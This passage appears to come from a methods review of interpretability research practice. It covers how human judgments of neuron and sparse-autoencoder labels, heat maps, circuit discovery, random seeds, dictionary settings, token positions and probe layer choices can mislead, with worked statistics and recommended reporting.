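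The harder test would be unfair if the unit behaved one way for the very top images and another way for the rest. The team checked for this by looking for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, and found a single smooth one. More likely, people had learned what the most extreme images looked like, which told them little about how the unit usually responds. When a paper shows only top examples, its label is therefore best read as a description of those examples.

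### Features in language models and sparse autoencoders

People might find SAE features easier to judge than single units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested how well people can recognize such features without labels. A rater saw five short texts, four of which activated the same feature, and had to find the one that did not. The four came from the same randomly chosen tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test covered weak activations as well as strong ones.

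Across 56 features from a small language model, people picked the odd text out 65% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Their accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and lower for weak ones, though still better than chance. It also varied by feature, exceeding 80% on a third of them and falling below 30% on one in seven. The results for weak activations are more encouraging than the vision results, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

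The two researchers did the rating themselves. The task had a fixed solution, so they could not mark their own wrong answers as right, and they did not know which part of the range the texts came from. But they knew these methods well, and people less familiar with them might have done worse. Each feature had only about 10 to 20 trials, so the score for any single feature is rough.

Expectations can influence the result more when people write or choose the labels. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted SAE features into categories and agreed on 84.2% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was high at 0.79. But both experts could see the same suggestions from the language model GPT-4o, so they may have agreed because the pattern was clear or because they followed the same suggestions. A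 third expert who had not seen the suggestions could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which 21 people looked at five top-activating images for each of two SAE features, named what they saw, and predicted the features' activations on other images. The team chose both features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. It also removed responses in which the descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. This is a defensible way to exclude people who weren't paying attention, but it also excludes people who looked carefully and found no pattern, whose failure is part of what such a study is supposed to measure.

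Poor labels can also cause errors later, when other researchers use them as correct answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a manual review of 100 cases in which a model's description of a feature scored zero against the existing label. Another language model had written these labels from top examples. The reviewers traced 43.5% of the failures to an ambiguous or wrong label, and found the model being tested clearly at fault in only 27%. Since the sample contained only failures, it doesn't show what share of all labels are bad.

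### Heat maps of game-playing agents

Researchers tend to build longer explanations from heat maps than from labels, particularly when the network is playing a game. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used heat maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It found 46 claims based on heat maps in 11 of the 90 papers it covered. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also explained the agent's behavior, and they gave further experimental evidence for only three.

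Some of the claims would have been hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that it had not. Atrey and colleagues think that researchers' expectations strongly shape such accounts, but they infer this from the claims they read and did not measure it separately.

They then tested three explanations on agents they had trained themselves. The best known concerns Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A skilled player opens a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Heat maps often light up around the tunnel, and the proposed explanation is that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels.

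If that were the explanation, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this in a version of the game that let them move objects. The highlight on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the whole pattern of bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted it to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the highlight. Because the highlight depended heavily on where the tunnel was, it could not be a general sign that the agent had recognized one. The agent may still have aimed at some tunnels, since the experiment tested the evidence for the claim more directly than the agent's aim.

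The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The heat map often highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The team altered the display in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the highlighting stayed almost the same. The display affected the agent's play, but the heat map did not show how much or in what way.

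In the last case, the heat map seemed to highlight enemies as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed this pattern (a correlation of −0.28 between distance and highlighting), while another showed a weak pattern in the opposite direction (0.12). A researcher who happened to watch the first enemy could have published a statistically significant result. When the team moved the enemies closer or farther away, the first enemy's correlation shrank to −0.03, and none of the others exceeded 0.07 in either direction.

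Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses and suggest a template for stating them: a concept is highlighted, so the agent has learned a particular representation, which results in a particular behavior. For Breakout, the hypothesis could be that the bricks are highlighted, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to send the ball there. A researcher can then test each part by moving the bricks to see whether the highlight follows and checking where the agent sends the ball.

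### Intuition and falsifiability

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that these failures all occur because a striking picture makes people feel they understand the network, whether or not the picture represents it accurately. They compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in an inkblot. Visual inspection also encourages cherry-picking, which can be unintentional, and adds researcher degrees of freedom because nobody has fixed in advance what counts as a match.

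They argue that researchers assume, usually without checking, that the method reflects something real about the network and that the example shown is typical. They illustrate the first assumption with a neuron that responds to random static. A method that searches for the neuron's ideal input might produce a plain gray square, which looks nothing like static.

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep their intuitions but turn them into claims that could fail, and they show how to strengthen one in stages:

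- "Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work" is too vague to test.
- "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" can fail, but finding a few such neurons says little about whether the network needs them.
- "Switching off selective neurons should lower accuracy" predicts the result of an intervention.
- "Switching off neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are" is much more specific. They add a rival prediction: if the network spreads the information over many neurons, removing a direction that combines several of them should do more damage than removing single neurons.

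Defenders of visual inspection have a good answer to part of this criticism. Chris Olah, who led the development of the feature visualizations in these experiments, had conceded in 2017 that they would never be enough alone. The 2020 essay *Zoom In*, by Olah and his colleagues, compares their work to the early natural sciences, in which careful observation came before good theories and measurements. They gave seven kinds of evidence for their claim that some units detect curves. In three tests that could each have contradicted the claim, they drew artificial curves at different angles, rotated photographs to see whether one unit stopped responding as the next one started, and wrote a set of weights by hand that reproduced the behavior.

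The experiments with human participants also partly support the defenders. People who saw only pictures predicted extreme activations far better than chance, and the units researchers had picked out were not much easier to predict than random ones. Paulo and Belrose add that a feature can be interpretable without having a short description in words, so a poor label doesn't prove that the viewer has misunderstood the feature.

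But few labels receive anything like seven kinds of evidence. Looking at pictures was a reasonable way to discover the curve units, and the later tests make the claim about them believable. A reader who sees a grid of top images and a confidently worded label has only the pictures as evidence. The sharp drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile is a good reason to ask for more evidence before relying on the label.

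### A procedure for labeling a unit

Random sampling solves part of the problem, but it works poorly for rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 contains a lizard, a random sample of 100 will probably contain none. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore draw images more often when the unit responds strongly and an image model rates the concept as likely to be present. They correct for this by weighting each image by p/q, where p is its chance of selection in a purely random sample and q is its actual chance. An image that was 50 times more likely to be drawn counts for one fiftieth as much. This method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about one thirtieth as many human ratings.

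Rater errors matter more for rare concepts too. Oikarinen and colleagues found that crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, workers with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Several people should therefore rate each image.

A researcher can combine these lessons as follows:

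1. **Sample before interpreting.** Divide the unit's activation range into ten groups with equal numbers of inputs, and draw five at random from each. Add random inputs that don't activate the unit. Look at the top examples as well, but keep them separate.
2. **Allow "no label" as an answer.** The instructions in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tell a labeling model to answer "Unlabelable" when the sentences have no common thread, and not to force a label on a weak pattern. People need the same option.
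3. **Write down what would refute the label.** For "dog", this could be: "I will drop this label if fewer than 80% of new dog pictures activate the unit, or if cats activate it as strongly." The researcher should choose the numbers before collecting these pictures.
4. **Test the label from both sides.** Use new inputs that fit it, to see whether it is too broad, and close alternatives that don't fit, to see whether it is too narrow. For the "Hates" feature, other verbs in film titles and "hates" in ordinary sentences would have been good choices.
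5. **Show the failures.** Print a random sample beside the top examples, including inputs that activate the unit but don't match the label, and inputs that match but leave it inactive. Report how many units the researcher examined, how the published ones were chosen, and how many received no label.

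## Choosing the prompts, models and random seeds

A label or circuit can pass every check on the inputs a researcher used and still fail on others. The evidence for a claim such as "the model copies names" usually comes from a set of prompts that someone wrote or generated, often tested on a single model from one training run. Those prompts are a small sample of what people might type. The model is also one of many that training could have produced, depending on the random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the network's starting weights.

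The choices of prompts and seeds are also researcher degrees of freedom. A researcher can drop a prompt template on which the attention head being studied has no effect, or retrain a sparse autoencoder with new seeds until a hoped-for feature appears.

### A hundred prompts from five templates

Researchers often generate prompts by filling in a template, such as "When [name] and [name] went to the [place]". Prompts from the same template tend to give similar results, so the twentieth adds much less information than the first. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it by calculating an effective sample size:

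n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number of prompts per template, and r is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. If r is 0, the template makes no difference. If r is 1, every prompt from a template gives the same result, so the researcher effectively has one observation per template.

Suppose a researcher measures an effect on 100 prompts, 20 from each of 5 templates, and r is 0.5. Then m is 20, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the effective sample size is 100 / 10.5, or about 9.5. The error bars should be about 3.2 times as wide as for 100 independent prompts.

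| Prompts | Templates | Prompts per template | Effective sample size if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 66.7 |

Generating ten times as many prompts from the same five templates barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by r. If r were also 0.5 in the GPT-2 study that used sentences about Mary and John, its 100,000 sentences from 15 templates would provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones.

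A researcher can estimate r from the results. Let W be the average variance within a template, and let B be m times the variance of the template averages. Then r is roughly (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W). For example, if m is 20, W is 0.5 and the template averages have a variance of 0.525, then B is 10.5 and r is 10 / 20, or 0.5. Five templates give only a rough estimate, so it is sensible to try a range of values for r. In the example above, the effective sample size would be about 21 if r were 0.2 and about 6 if r were 0.8.

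The formula assumes that the templates are a fair sample of the wordings the claim covers. Five templates written by one person are probably more alike than a fair sample would be, and the formula can't correct for that. It also applies only to averages, such as a mean logit difference, so researchers have to repeat the search on different data to find out how much a circuit depends on the sample.

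### How much a circuit changes with the data and the method

Automated circuit discovery scores the importance of each edge (a connection between two components) on every prompt, then averages the scores and keeps the highest-scoring edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treated the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample and measured how much it varies.

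They used three standard tasks: completing the Mary and John sentences, choosing a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. They ran these on GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and the version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. For each combination of task and model, they created 100 datasets by bootstrap resampling (drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed). They searched for a circuit in each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs.

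They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in either. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 16, the index is 16 / 24, or 0.67. The average under resampling was 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means that they share about 72% of their edges.

Méloux and colleagues also tried new datasets of the same kind and, for two of the tasks, paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average overlap for each.

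| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New dataset | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Years, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verbs, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Verbs, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verbs, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

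Paraphrasing seems to change circuits less than resampling does, with an average overlap of 0.80. But resampling should change the circuit less than a new dataset does, because it reuses the original prompts. The table doesn't show this, probably because its columns compare circuits of different quality. On the name task, the Llama circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for new datasets and 16% for paraphrases. This makes the table weak evidence about which change matters most, though it is still good evidence that circuits vary.

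The team then kept the data fixed and changed the method. They tried seven settings, varying how scores were estimated, how scores were combined across prompts, and what replaced a removed activation. In Llama Instruct, the overlap between a setting's circuit and the median circuit of the seven fell as low as 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on the name task. Given the sizes of the circuits, that is 3 shared edges out of 35 and 1 out of 14.

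Both figures partly reflect how small the circuits were. A 10-edge circuit can't score above 0.36 against a 28-edge one, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. On the name task, all seven circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so none of them described the model well and their low overlap is less surprising. The result on the year task is harder to dismiss, because the two circuits there were about equally faithful, each disagreeing with the full model on about 20% of inputs, and still shared almost no edges. A researcher who expected a particular edge to matter could have chosen the setting that included it and reported a respectable faithfulness score.

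Part of the variation comes from the model. When the team patched each edge exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean effect. Exact patching is slow, so most studies estimate the effect from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change. With the basic gradient method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

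The circuits were not arbitrary, however. When the team varied many settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges, and the most common edge appeared in about 92% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In their results, only the verb circuit in GPT-2 small, which has a single edge, meets this threshold. Even a high score would not show that a circuit holds for other wordings. When prompts come from five templates, nearly every resample includes all five, so resampling whole templates is a better test.

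### Better scores and interchangeable circuits

Two other groups have since studied where this variation comes from. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of it to the scoring method. The usual method, EAP-IG, moves from one input to another in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. The paper's method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step.

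For example, suppose an activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps and rises to 2 during the second, with gradients of 5 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, giving 2 × 3 = 6, and most of that score comes from the first step, when the activation didn't change. CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step, giving 5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's scores rank the branches by how much patching each one changes the output. EAP-IG's scores can rank them in the wrong order.

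Tests of CEAP and EAP-IG used four models and, for each task, four subsets of 1,000 prompts, with templates kept separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about equally faithful. This weakens one reading of the low overlaps between methods, because if one scoring method is better, a disagreement may only mean that the worse one is wrong.

The choice of template was a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on the verb task in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups depending on the prompt's template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A "task circuit" averaged over all the templates would mix at least two different circuits. Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

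They also found that a few prompts can distort an average faithfulness score. The score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it can become very large on a prompt where the full model's effect is close to zero. In one case, the error rose from 0.27 to about 80 as they added edges to the circuit, although adding edges should have reduced the error. A researcher who drops such prompts after seeing the scores can greatly improve the average, so researchers have to set the rule for excluding prompts before they see the scores.

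Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits with different edges do different things. In their main task, copying, the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and should produce the target. They kept this format fixed and filled it with words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, plus a mixture. They made three independent draws for each of these five conditions in each of five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, which gave them 75 circuits.

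The circuits differed even between draws from the same frequency band. Their average overlap ranged from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest, and overlap between bands was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower. But a circuit worked almost equally well on new draws from its own band. When the team added the edges found for only one band to the edges that all conditions shared, accuracy on the other conditions improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions did nearly as well as a complete circuit.

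Such a result could mean that the test can't detect real differences. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that six of the networks used different components for each rule. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

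In the largest model, copying circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but those found with common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The team attributes the gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges. A smaller replication on verb agreement also showed broad transfer, but not the same asymmetry.

Other results suggest that what a circuit does is more stable than its list of edges. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two random draws of examples had overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the directions computed from them to change the model's behavior were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Circuits described by whole components also vary less than those described by edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three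 seeds for twelve combinations of model and task. But a stable circuit may still reproduce the model's behavior poorly. When the researchers set everything outside these circuits to zero, the circuits' scores for reproducing the behavior ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

The two replies disagree on one point. Wu and colleagues infer from low overlap that templates use different circuits, while Makou and colleagues warn against inferring different mechanisms from different edges. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit taken from another prompt and meant to encourage plural verbs, and the model favored singular verbs instead, but one case can't show how often that happens. Makou and colleagues changed only the words inserted into a fixed template, so their results don't resolve the disagreement either. The natural next experiment is to find a circuit with one template and test it on the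 others.

Neither reply justifies relying on a diagram of edges from a single search. Makou and colleagues found that 27% to 79% of edges were missing from at least one of the three draws from the same band. The claim that these particular edges are the mechanism does not hold up under such changes, although a claim about what the circuit computes may, as it did on the copying task.

### Training the same sparse autoencoder twice

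The features of an SAE also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired features across the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

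Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in an average SAE appeared in none of the others.

Unshared features tended to have worse labels, but some had very good ones. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example to show that such features exist, so it doesn't indicate how common they are, but it does show that a convincing label doesn't guarantee that a feature would appear again.

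Later work is more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. They compared only the decoder weights, which is a more lenient test than Paulo and Belrose's, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

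Removing the stable features also harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable features mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

Unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space each time, so they were not pure noise. Using artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that an SAE can find such a region without recovering the individual features in it, though they don't claim that this explains every unstable feature. More training made features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

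Comparing seeds can also reveal a problem that label scores miss. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared across seeds, yet automatic labels could still score well.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that every SAE study should measure consistency between runs. They pair the features of two SAEs and average the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. They reached about 0.80 on language-model activations with TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of features to be active at once. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which counts only matches above a threshold, because partial matches also raise an average.

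Researchers disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. On artificial data, TopK SAEs recovered the true features better than standard SAEs, scoring 0.97 against 0.63. On real language models, Paulo and Belrose found standard SAEs more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues did too, but the standard SAEs in their comparison reconstructed activations less accurately. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the SAE's encoder with a separate optimization for each input and improved feature consistency by 17.6% over the average of six SAE methods.

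Researchers who use published SAEs should check how the developers set the seeds, because two SAEs with the same seed are not independent evidence that a feature will reappear. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think the shared seed probably helped another team match features between neighboring layers.

### From one model to others

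When a language model is retrained from a different random seed, the same ability may form in a different part of the model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how attention heads in a very small model, Pythia-14M, help it interpret ambiguous words. Versions trained from different seeds developed this ability in much the same way, but the key heads were in different layers. A paper that studied only one version could have identified the right layer for that version and wrongly assumed it was the same in the others.

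A mechanism's function may carry over to other models better than its location. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, in which the algorithm for the Mary and John task stayed the same while the components carrying it out changed. This is encouraging, but models in one family share training data and much of their design. Five Pythia models therefore provide less evidence than five independent models would, just as twenty prompts from one template provide less evidence than twenty independent prompts.

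Pooling results from several models can also create patterns that exist in none of them. Across Makou and colleagues' five models, the share of edges common to all conditions had a correlation of 0.96 with the relative size of the circuit, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. The pooled correlation reflected differences between models, so a study with several models should report results for each one separately.

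Researchers can't draw models at random. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that developers release few models with several training seeds, and that the available models reflect research and commercial interests. It recommends Pythia and OLMo 2 as practical options. It also argues that a study doesn't need to test every kind of generalization. For example, testing a claim that an attention head always appears in a certain layer requires models trained with several seeds, but may not require checkpoints from during training.

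### What to choose and what to report

The researcher should first write down which inputs and models the claim is meant to cover. If it covers English sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant noun, the prompts should include several kinds of sentence, and more than one person should write the templates. When the total number of prompts is limited, it is usually better to use more templates with fewer prompts each. The paper should report results separately for each template, including those on which the effect was weak or absent, and give the effective sample size next to any average.

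Resampling 100 times may take too much compute for circuits. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three independent searches, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. They also advise testing each circuit on the other conditions before claiming that two circuits work differently.

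*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, sets a good example for work with SAEs. Its researchers trained three SAEs per network from different seeds, matched their features, and compared the average similarity with that of two random dictionaries of the same size. Readers need this comparison to know how much similarity the matching would produce by itself. Researchers who rely on one feature should also report how many of the SAEs it appeared in.

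The final choice is how broadly to word the claim. A second training seed of the same model tests whether the finding was an accident of one run, and a model from another family tests whether it depends on one developer's data and design. If neither is available, the title should name the model. An invented example shows how little space all this takes:

> We tested GPT-2 small on 600 prompts from 30 templates written by three people. We chose the templates before measuring any activations and excluded none. Results within a template had a correlation of 0.2, so the effective sample size is 125. The effect appeared in 24 templates, and the appendix lists the other six. Five circuit searches, each on a different set of templates, had an average overlap of 0.61, and we report only the edges found in at least three searches. We have not tested other training seeds or model families.

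## Choosing layers, token positions and dictionary settings

After choosing a model and prompts, a researcher still has to decide which layers and token positions to examine and which dictionary settings to use. Suppose the model has 32 layers. The researcher could read activations at 3 token positions (such as the last token, the subject's name and the end of the first sentence) and analyze them with SAEs of 4 dictionary sizes and 3 sparsity levels. That gives 32 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 1,152 possible analyses of the same prompts, and the paper may report one.

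Few researchers run all 1,152, and neighboring layers often give similar results, so there are fewer than 1,152 independent chances of a lucky finding. But moving to another layer after a disappointing result is still a forking path.

Studies of steering have even more options. **Steering** means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes, and the strength is the size of the addition. The table gives a good reason for each choice and an example of making it after seeing the result. The reported setting looks the same either way, so readers can't tell how the researcher chose it unless the researcher explains this in the paper.

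| Choice | A good reason | A choice made after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | It scored best on separate validation data | It scored best on the data in the main chart |
| Token position | The claim is about that token | The last token showed no effect |
| Dictionary size | It did best on a similar task with other data | Only this size had a feature that fits the story |
| Sparsity | A diagnostic test pointed to this level before the search began | The hoped-for feature looked cleanest at this level |
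| Feature to show | It ranked first under a fixed rule, or came from a random draw | It had the most striking examples |
| Steering strength | It was the highest that kept practice replies coherent | It had the largest effect on the reported prompts |
| Threshold | It came from earlier work or a random baseline | It gave about as many matches as the researcher expected |

### Dictionary size and sparsity

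Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough SAE would find a single correct list of a network's features, as some researchers had hoped. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. For each of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, they found the most similar direction in the smallest. For 657 features (43%), the best match had a cosine similarity below 0.7. One of these features responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches had similarities of only about 0.3. Someone who had searched only the smallest dictionary could have concluded that GPT-2 has no such feature.

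Adding features below the 0.7 cutoff to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so those features contained information the smaller SAE had missed. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a match. The 43% still depends on the cutoff, which they chose after exploring the data. They used a cutoff of 0.4 for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Larger dictionaries also split features. In an earlier study cited by Leask and colleagues, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, including one for letters and one for digits. Features can also merge. A small dictionary might have separate features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a single feature for "blue square", which is sparser because only one feature has to be active. To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the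 directions in a 49,152-feature dictionary. It broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. These decompositions are incomplete, explaining only 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, a claim that a model has a feature for Einstein may depend as much on the dictionary size as on the model. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

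Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some SAE sparsity levels are mistaken, although researchers often treat sparsity as a trade-off in which more active features improve reconstruction but make the SAE harder to read. On artificial data built from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at once, an SAE that allowed 11 active features recovered all 50. When the SAE allowed only 5, every feature in its dictionary became a mixture of features that tend to occur together. When it allowed 18, many features were still correct.

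Reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, would not have revealed the problem. The SAE with 5 active features had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the correct features under the same limit.

Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real language model. Mixed features tend to resemble one another, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average similarity between the directions in a dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply below about 200 active features, and simple probes on the SAEs worked best at roughly the same number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100. The similarity curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, so the test is better at ruling out numbers that are too low than at finding the best one. The SAEs in Leask's study had only 35 to 44 active features, which may have contributed to the merging.

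Some evidence suggests that these settings matter less. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that standard scores for SAEs barely changed across a wide range of dictionary sizes and between 16 and 32 active features. But stable scores don't show that the features stayed the same. In a larger model, a tiny dictionary with only four active features also got a similar automatic interpretability score, even though it reconstructed activations much worse. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared 88 SAE configurations and found none that was best on every measure of interpretability, so a researcher can justify any of several settings by choosing the measure afterward.

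How much the choice of SAE matters also depends on the type of token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared two families of SAEs on the number of layers in which a token's feature was necessary. The two families gave similar counts for 93% of code and math tokens, but only 29% of function words, such as "the".

### Token positions

To find out whether a feature matters, researchers often switch it off at one token and measure how much the model's predictions change. The feature may be active at a hundred tokens in the test text, and researchers usually choose the one where it is strongest. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE, so researchers usually end up testing two SAEs at different tokens.

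Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights and changed one training choice in each, so a feature could be followed across all six. Any two SAEs had the same strongest token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. Google's published SAEs agreed more often, but even the best pair agreed on only 48% of matched features. Using more text reduced agreement because it gave each feature more places to be active.

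Disagreement between SAEs about which features mattered accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects in one model and 11.9% in the other when each SAE was tested at its own strongest tokens. At shared tokens, these figures fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. Noël had concluded in an earlier draft that causal importance isn't a property of the feature, but withdrew that conclusion after this test. The comparison covers two models from one family, and only features that were active at the same token in all six SAEs. Noël also checked five published papers that used this kind of test. None gave a general rule for choosing the token position, though one named the token it had used.

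The unit of measurement can reverse a result. Noël compared rare features from a trained SAE with similarly rare ones from a random dictionary. The trained features had smaller effects (a trained-to-random ratio of 0.68), but larger effects (a ratio of 1.69) once Noël divided each effect by the size of the change to the activations. Both differences were statistically significant.

### Choosing a layer for a probe

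A researcher who trains a probe at every layer gets one score per layer, and the highest is partly luck. The usual solution is to choose the layer on validation data and then report its score on separate test data. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much researchers gain by choosing on the test data instead:

π = max M_test(s) − M_test(ŝ)

Here M_test(s) is the test score at layer s, and ŝ is the layer with the best validation score. Suppose layer 14 has the best test score, 0.84, but layer 10 has the best validation score and scores 0.78 on the test. Then π is 0.06, and the researcher should report 0.78.

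In networks trained on recordings of brain waves, π averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, choosing the layer on the test data reversed the answer to whether an inner layer did better than the output layer. The problem can be much smaller in language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found average gains of only 0.001 to 0.019. Test set size may explain part of the difference, since one brain-wave benchmark had just two people in its test set.

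Validation data can also lead researchers to choose the wrong layer if they differ from the data the probe will later be used on. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard validation rule picked layers 4 and 5 for two probes, which then did poorly on most evaluations. The researchers used a different rule for these probes, which picked layers 22 and 36. Making an exception for two probes is a researcher degree of freedom, but the researchers also reported the results for the early layers, so readers can see what difference it made.

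### Choosing where and how strongly to steer

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model can tell where researchers have added a vector to its activations. At one setting, a probe identified the location correctly 83.1% of the time, but the model's own answers were correct only 37.7% of the time. At the layer and strength where the model answered best, its accuracy was 89.6%. Reporting only one of the model's two scores could have made it look either bad or good at the task. The paper reports both, and discloses that the researchers chose the main setting after seeing the results for the others.

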